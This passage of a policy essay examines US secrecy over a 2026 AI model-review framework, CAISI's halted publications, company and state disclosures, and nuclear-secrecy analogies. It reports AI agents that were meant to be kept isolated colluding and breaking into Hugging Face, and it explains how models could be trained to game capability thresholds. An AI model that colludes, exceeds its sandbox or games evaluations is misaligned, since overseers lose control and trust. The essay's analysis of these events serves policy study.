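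Officials told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", wording that does not quite match the standard for either Secret or Top Secret.

The claim that the framework is internal deliberation looks weaker. The exemption for deliberation is meant to let officials argue freely before they make a decision, and courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they already apply. The government might answer that the document of 31 July was still a draft, or that it records advice to the president. A judge could probably settle the question quickly by reading the seven pages in private, but judges seldom do this.

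The government pointed only to the draft order, which includes discussion with its lawyers, for the framework's legal authority. Allen's claim that the framework has no legal authority of any kind may go too far, since a voluntary arrangement needs much less authority than a licence and the president's order is public. But the order contains little about why officials may help decide which of a company's customers get a new model first.

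The first message about those customers is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework and one day before Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to its trusted partners. Officials were apparently clearing customers case by case before they had finished writing the rules. Officials say they drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. By the government's account, then, information that began as a commercial secret is now also classified.

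### The testing centre stops publishing

The Commerce Department already had a small office for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It worked with companies before they released new models, and it published some of its findings. In September 2025 it reported significant security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model.

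In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, officials were increasingly worried about people using models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given the centre's work to somebody else.

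Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected within weeks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported giving the NSA a larger role in AI security, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that publishing DeepSeek's security weaknesses lets businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

Five months later the centre was still not publishing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre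 more money and influence.

The centre had other problems besides secrecy. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement left after a few months. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. With so little money and no permanent leader, the centre might have published less anyway, but it was reportedly told to stop before most of these problems could have had much effect.

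### Does the framework need to be secret?

The White House has not publicly explained why it won't release the framework, but others have offered reasons. The Next Web suggests that a published framework would tell sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it overlooks. A Semafor columnist adds that the reviews give the government early notice of new ways to attack and defend computers, which it would want to keep private in any case.

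There are good reasons to hide the tests that determine which models are covered. Suppose a model is covered if it can break into at least 60 of 100 practice networks. A company that knew this could train its model to stop at 59, and one that knew which networks were used could train its model to do well on them without making it better at real attacks. A foreign government that read the results would learn which American models were worth stealing.

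But the order already provides for classified tests. The framework is supposed to describe how a company submits a model, who may use it during the review and how officials will protect it. The Next Web also distinguishes the tests from the review process, and points out that an attacker gains little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the White House asking for the standards, requirements and structure of the process, while accepting that it might have to withhold some parts. Semafor reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right supported the letter.

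The Semafor columnist also offers a less flattering defence, which is that the government isn't hiding much because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. A seven-page framework is consistent with this. If he is right, though, publishing it would do little harm and would stop people from assuming that the government has checked more than it has.

Chris McGuire, a specialist in technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). His objection is hard to answer because the system is voluntary, and companies outside the first group can't sensibly decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The government could still have a sound reason for withholding particular passages, but the public would have more reason to believe that if officials had released the rest.

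### What companies and states have disclosed

Some information has become easier to get. Companies now publish accounts of dangerous behaviour by their own models, which would have been hard to imagine in 2019. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped several scientists from using its Claude model for research that could have helped produce biological weapons, according to CBS News.

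The most detailed disclosures followed a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Fortune reports that Anthropic confirmed its own models had broken into other organisations' systems three times.

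OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. So the case is weak evidence that companies will report accidents nobody else has noticed. METR's investigation went well beyond a company's own account. But outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, and the company can stop using them, as the Associated Press points out.

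In September six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on monitoring their own models. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no commitment to publish the auditors' findings.

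Congress may press for more. Democrats won both houses in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their links with the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A committee with subpoena power is more likely to see the framework than a campaign group is, though it might have to keep what it reads secret.

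State laws impose firmer duties. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new frontier model. They may cut passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

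California thus makes companies publish the kind of document that the federal government withholds, though it discloses less about accidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within fifteen days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

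## Which lessons of nuclear secrecy apply to AI

The testing framework of 2026 covers models that companies are about to release. Some researchers have considered going further and controlling the ideas behind the models, as the government has controlled nuclear research since 1946. Others see the same history as a warning against secrecy, or doubt that the bomb is a very useful comparison for AI.

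### The case for classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine how Congress could adapt the Atomic Energy Act to AI. Agencies would be able to classify certain kinds of AI research, including work by companies and universities, and publishing it would carry the same penalties as publishing other classified information. A separate licensing system would cover AI models. They pair classification with licensing because published methods could help malicious groups or rival governments build their own dangerous models.

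Governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created its aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster may be too late for a system that exceeds human intelligence. They offer classification as an example of a policy that could withstand a legal challenge, but do not say that it should come first. As evidence that nuclear secrecy worked, they note that no terrorist group is known to have a bomb, but controls on uranium and plutonium could explain that just as well.

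The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as academic work. A federal trial court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher infer that courts would probably protect training methods, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which only a machine can use.

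Classifying a training method would therefore be a prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the danger more believable, but they probably would not satisfy a court, because an attack by a finished model does not show that publishing a particular paper would cause another attack.

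Licensing AI models would be easier to defend in court. Courts have accepted licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Courts can also accept a more distant risk as grounds for a restriction. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching two terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, even though the government hadn't proved that either group was about to attack the United States.

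In Mark and Scher's view, no agency can do any of this without a new law, and even with one, an agency might be too slow. Once an agency has drafted an important rule, the White House may take 90 days to review it, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting drafting the rule or answering comments. Congress could waive them, and there are exceptions for military matters and emergencies, but waiving them would remove one of the few chances for outsiders to object before the rule took effect.

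### How secrecy affected decisions in the 1940s

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control and concludes that secrecy can badly damage deliberation and trust. Much of the damage comes from the power secrecy gives to whoever controls the information. Groves could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents did not know what he knew. In early 1946 he convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush, Szilard and the chemist James Conant had expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules had made it hard for them to argue this during the war.

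Secrecy also misled military planners. A January 1946 plan called for dropping 98 atomic bombs on seventeen Soviet cities and keeping another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had fewer than ten, and none of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load bombs into aircraft.

The war plan is better evidence than the monopoly estimate, because Bush had warned Truman about an arms race in September 1945, so the president had heard a different view and could have asked for others. People outside the system were not always better judges. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, an error about as large as Groves's in the opposite direction. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps countries cooperate because it lets leaders make offers that their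 own public would punish, as it did before the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians.

Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about secrecy still applies to AI wherever a few people hold estimates that nobody else can check. If an intelligence official tells the president that American companies are two years ahead of China's, someone with the same information needs to be free to disagree. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend balancing any growth in secrecy by including technical experts and people with a wide range of views in the decisions.

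### Whether the ideas would leak anyway

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) is sceptical of secrecy because it is hard to maintain. In September 1941 a Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb, at about the time American scientists received the report. Ord thinks that if governments could not protect such work during a war, similar work may be much harder to protect in peacetime or in a commercial company.

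Some people have proposed leaving AI safety research until a laboratory is about to build very powerful AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Ord rejects this idea because leaks would keep rival teams close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. If a laboratory had a year's lead and leaks cut it to four months, the laboratory could not finish nine months of safety work before a rival caught up. This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy to protect a lead, but it doesn't show that guarding a particular secret is pointless.

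Some of Ord's own history suggests that publishing can reveal less than silence. Papers on how to slow neutrons in a reactor, and on the element that decays into plutonium, appeared in prominent journals, yet foreign programmes that badly needed them seem not to have noticed them at the time. Soviet scientists did realise that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. AI companies employ many people to read their rivals' papers, so they are less likely to overlook an important result, and they may also notice when a rival stops publishing on a subject.

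According to Ord, one of the most important atomic secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Governments hesitated to spend a fortune on something that might not work. An AI company reveals the equivalent secret, that a new kind of model is feasible, when it puts the model on sale.

### Doubts about the comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one for AI and is misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be released for anyone to use and improve, and much of the harm would come from individuals misusing them after release. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power,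 because the heads of a few companies can make decisions that affect millions of people, much as a president can order a nuclear attack alone.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) points out that the basic physics of the bomb was already known in 1942 and the task was clear, while AI researchers cannot agree on how they would recognise general intelligence. The bomb's experts also worked under military control, whereas AI experts are spread across competing companies. Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later. Their doubt that AI would attract funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project is out of date. The project cost about $30 billion in today's money, and private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone, according to Mark and Scher, although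 that sum was spread across many companies.

Officials could write a list of nuclear secrets because they knew what a bomb required. An official deciding which AI papers were dangerous would often have to guess, and the incentives described earlier would encourage her to err on the side of secrecy.

Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, objected to calls for new Manhattan Projects on everything from cancer to cybersecurity. Secrecy allowed the original project's cost to grow from an estimated $400 million to $2 billion with hardly any scrutiny from Congress, and its purpose to shift from deterring Germany to bombing Japan with little debate. Open projects overspend too, but Congress was able to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion. Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project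 only against a threat comparable to a Nazi bomb. Some people think AI is such a threat, so his test does not settle whether AI warrants one, but they would still have to address the problems he describes.

Hatz defends the comparison between nuclear technology and AI by arguing that two technologies need not be alike for us to learn about one from the other. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right, and it suggests comparing how secrecy grows around each technology rather than arguing about whether AI resembles a bomb.

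In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that tight government control of AI is coming, whatever people conclude about history. States failed to control encryption because the technology offered few points of control, but advanced AI depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A government that controlled the best models could also use them to watch for rivals. Leicht would therefore try to shape this control by dividing it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. He may be too certain, since he also expects today's dangerous abilities to reach models that run on ordinary computers unless someone intervenes. But dividing the power would be sensible even if his forecast proved wrong.

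Wellerstein is more modest in his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues. He writes that nuclear history gives no simple answers about AI, except that today's choices will narrow later ones because such systems "are easier to create than to un-create." As he came to understand the censors' problems better, he saw fewer simple remedies, apart from small ones such as more money for the National Archives office that handles information requests. His conclusion doesn't rule out secrecy about AI, but it is a good reason to decide how any secrecy will end before imposing it.

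### Which mechanisms carry over

Restricted Data grew because Congress defined it by subject and researchers kept adding to the subject. The executive order of June 2026 instead selects models by their performance in cyber tests, so secrecy about AI does not yet grow in this way. If Congress copied the 1946 wording for AI, secrecy would probably spread faster than it did for nuclear research, because the methods that produce a model good at hacking also produce translators and medical assistants. Universities already teach many of these methods to graduate students.

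Even a definition based on what a model can do would cover more people over time. A law might restrict research on any model that can break into a certain kind of network, at a time when building one costs $100 million. If the cost halved every year, it would fall to about $3 million after five years, and the law would apply to hundreds of companies and universities instead of a handful. The danger would have spread too, but by then secrecy might do little to contain it.

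The one-sided incentives of officials apply fully to AI, but companies have a reason to seek the release of their models because they want to sell them. They have much less reason to seek the release of methods or unflattering test results, which would help rivals and critics. Officials will therefore probably release products quickly and information slowly. A single case from 2026 fits this expectation. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within weeks, but four months later it was still withholding every page of its rules for reviewing models.

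Declassifying information slowly would do more harm in AI than it did in nuclear weapons, where old designs stayed relevant for decades. If a company produced a new model every three months, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, it would produce forty models before a secret with the default ten-year term was declassified. A file explaining why officials had held up a model would become public long after anyone could use it to improve the rules. Faster turnover also makes early declassification safer, since test results for an obsolete model are of little use to a spy. But some information would stay sensitive much longer, such as a model's instructions for making a dangerous virus.

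AI companies already compartmentalize information, which can cause the same trouble as at Oak Ridge. The team that discovers a model's dangerous ability may not know how another team plans to use the model. But companies have an option that Groves lacked. They can lock up the file containing a model's weights, which most staff don't need to read, without stopping staff from talking. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five levels of security devised by researchers at RAND, the strictest of which is meant to stop the best-equipped foreign spies. Sella Nevo, who led the work, says that level would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models.

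Guarding the weights also makes sense because stolen weights are a finished model, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without plutonium. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to control uranium rather than knowledge. Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that without uranium "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb." Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since a thief cannot copy a chip the way they can copy a file.

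Securing a model's weights works best before the model goes on sale. Afterwards, a rival can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, as OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody knows how to reliably stop outsiders from extracting the weights of a model connected to the internet. Background checks like those used for nuclear work would also be difficult, because by one measure nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China.

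Selective disclosure works differently when the public can test the product. Readers of the Smyth Report could not check it by testing a bomb, but anyone with an account can test a released AI model for flaws. They cannot test models that a company is still using only internally, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. Removing information from a published report can also reveal that it matters. According to Ord, the first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products can shut a reactor down, but officials removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the problem was important. An AI company that deletes a paragraph from a published safety report risks drawing attention to it in the same way.

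### What to keep secret, and for how long

A narrow definition would protect the information that gives an adversary the most and costs everyone else the least.

| Information about an AI model | What an adversary would gain | What outsiders lose if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model | The chance to study or adapt it |
| Training methods | Help in building a similar model | Ideas for further research |
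| Questions in tests for dangerous abilities | A way to cheat on the tests | Some ability to judge the tests |
| Results of safety tests | Hints about which models to steal or attack | Warnings about unsafe products |
| Rules for government review | Very little | Knowledge of who decides, and by what right |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of the most dangerous models and for the test questions, and weakest for the rules. Training methods are the hardest to judge. Most would not meet the standard for secrecy that the National Academies panel proposed in 1982, because foreign laboratories are working on the same problems and may soon solve them.

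An expiry date helps only if officials let it take effect. Suppose they classify 100 AI findings a year, and each becomes public after a year unless someone renews the secrecy. If officials renew a fifth of the secrets each year, the number of secret findings will settle at about 125. If they renew nine-tenths, it will eventually reach about 1,000. A short term is therefore much more useful if officials must justify each renewal in writing to someone outside the agency than if they can renew with a signature.

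Publishing the rules is the easiest safeguard to adopt. All four conditions that courts have set for licensing schemes depend on it to some extent, because a company can hardly challenge a refusal under a standard it has never seen.

Independent reviewers can see what the public cannot, but their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to examine. The five experts who checked the Clipper chip's cipher were right about it, but the flaw was in the system around it. Reviewers of AI models therefore need to examine how a company stores, tests and uses a model, as well as the model itself. They also need to keep their access after an unwelcome finding. Leicht's division of power is a reason to have some of them answer to Congress rather than to the agency or company under review. Judges have seldom used their power to inspect classified documents, so a law would have to require reviews as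 well as permit them.

### When narrow rules miss a danger

The strongest objection to this is that nobody can list dangers in advance. A careful list of nuclear secrets from 1939 would have left out plutonium, which nobody had yet made, so the Berkeley physicists who unwittingly published a clue to it in 1940 would have had no reason to ask permission. An AI researcher might likewise publish a method that looks harmless but later makes biological weapons easier to design. Officials could not take the paper back once other people had copied it.

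A broad definition would catch more such papers only if the officials reading them recognised the danger, and they might miss it too, especially among thousands of harmless papers. A brief emergency hold would be better, like the hold of up to sixty days allowed by the terms of Adleman's 1980 grant. To hold private research, the government would have to persuade a judge, who could insist on hearing from an expert outside the agency. If officials had not shown the danger by the deadline, the author could publish.

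This would sometimes let a dangerous paper through. It might also become permanent in practice, as emergency measures often do. Mark and Scher mention that, because of the attacks of September 2001, courts let aviation officials skip public comment on a security rule issued in 2003. A law on AI research could reduce that risk by forbidding a second hold on the same paper and requiring the government to publish the number of holds each year.
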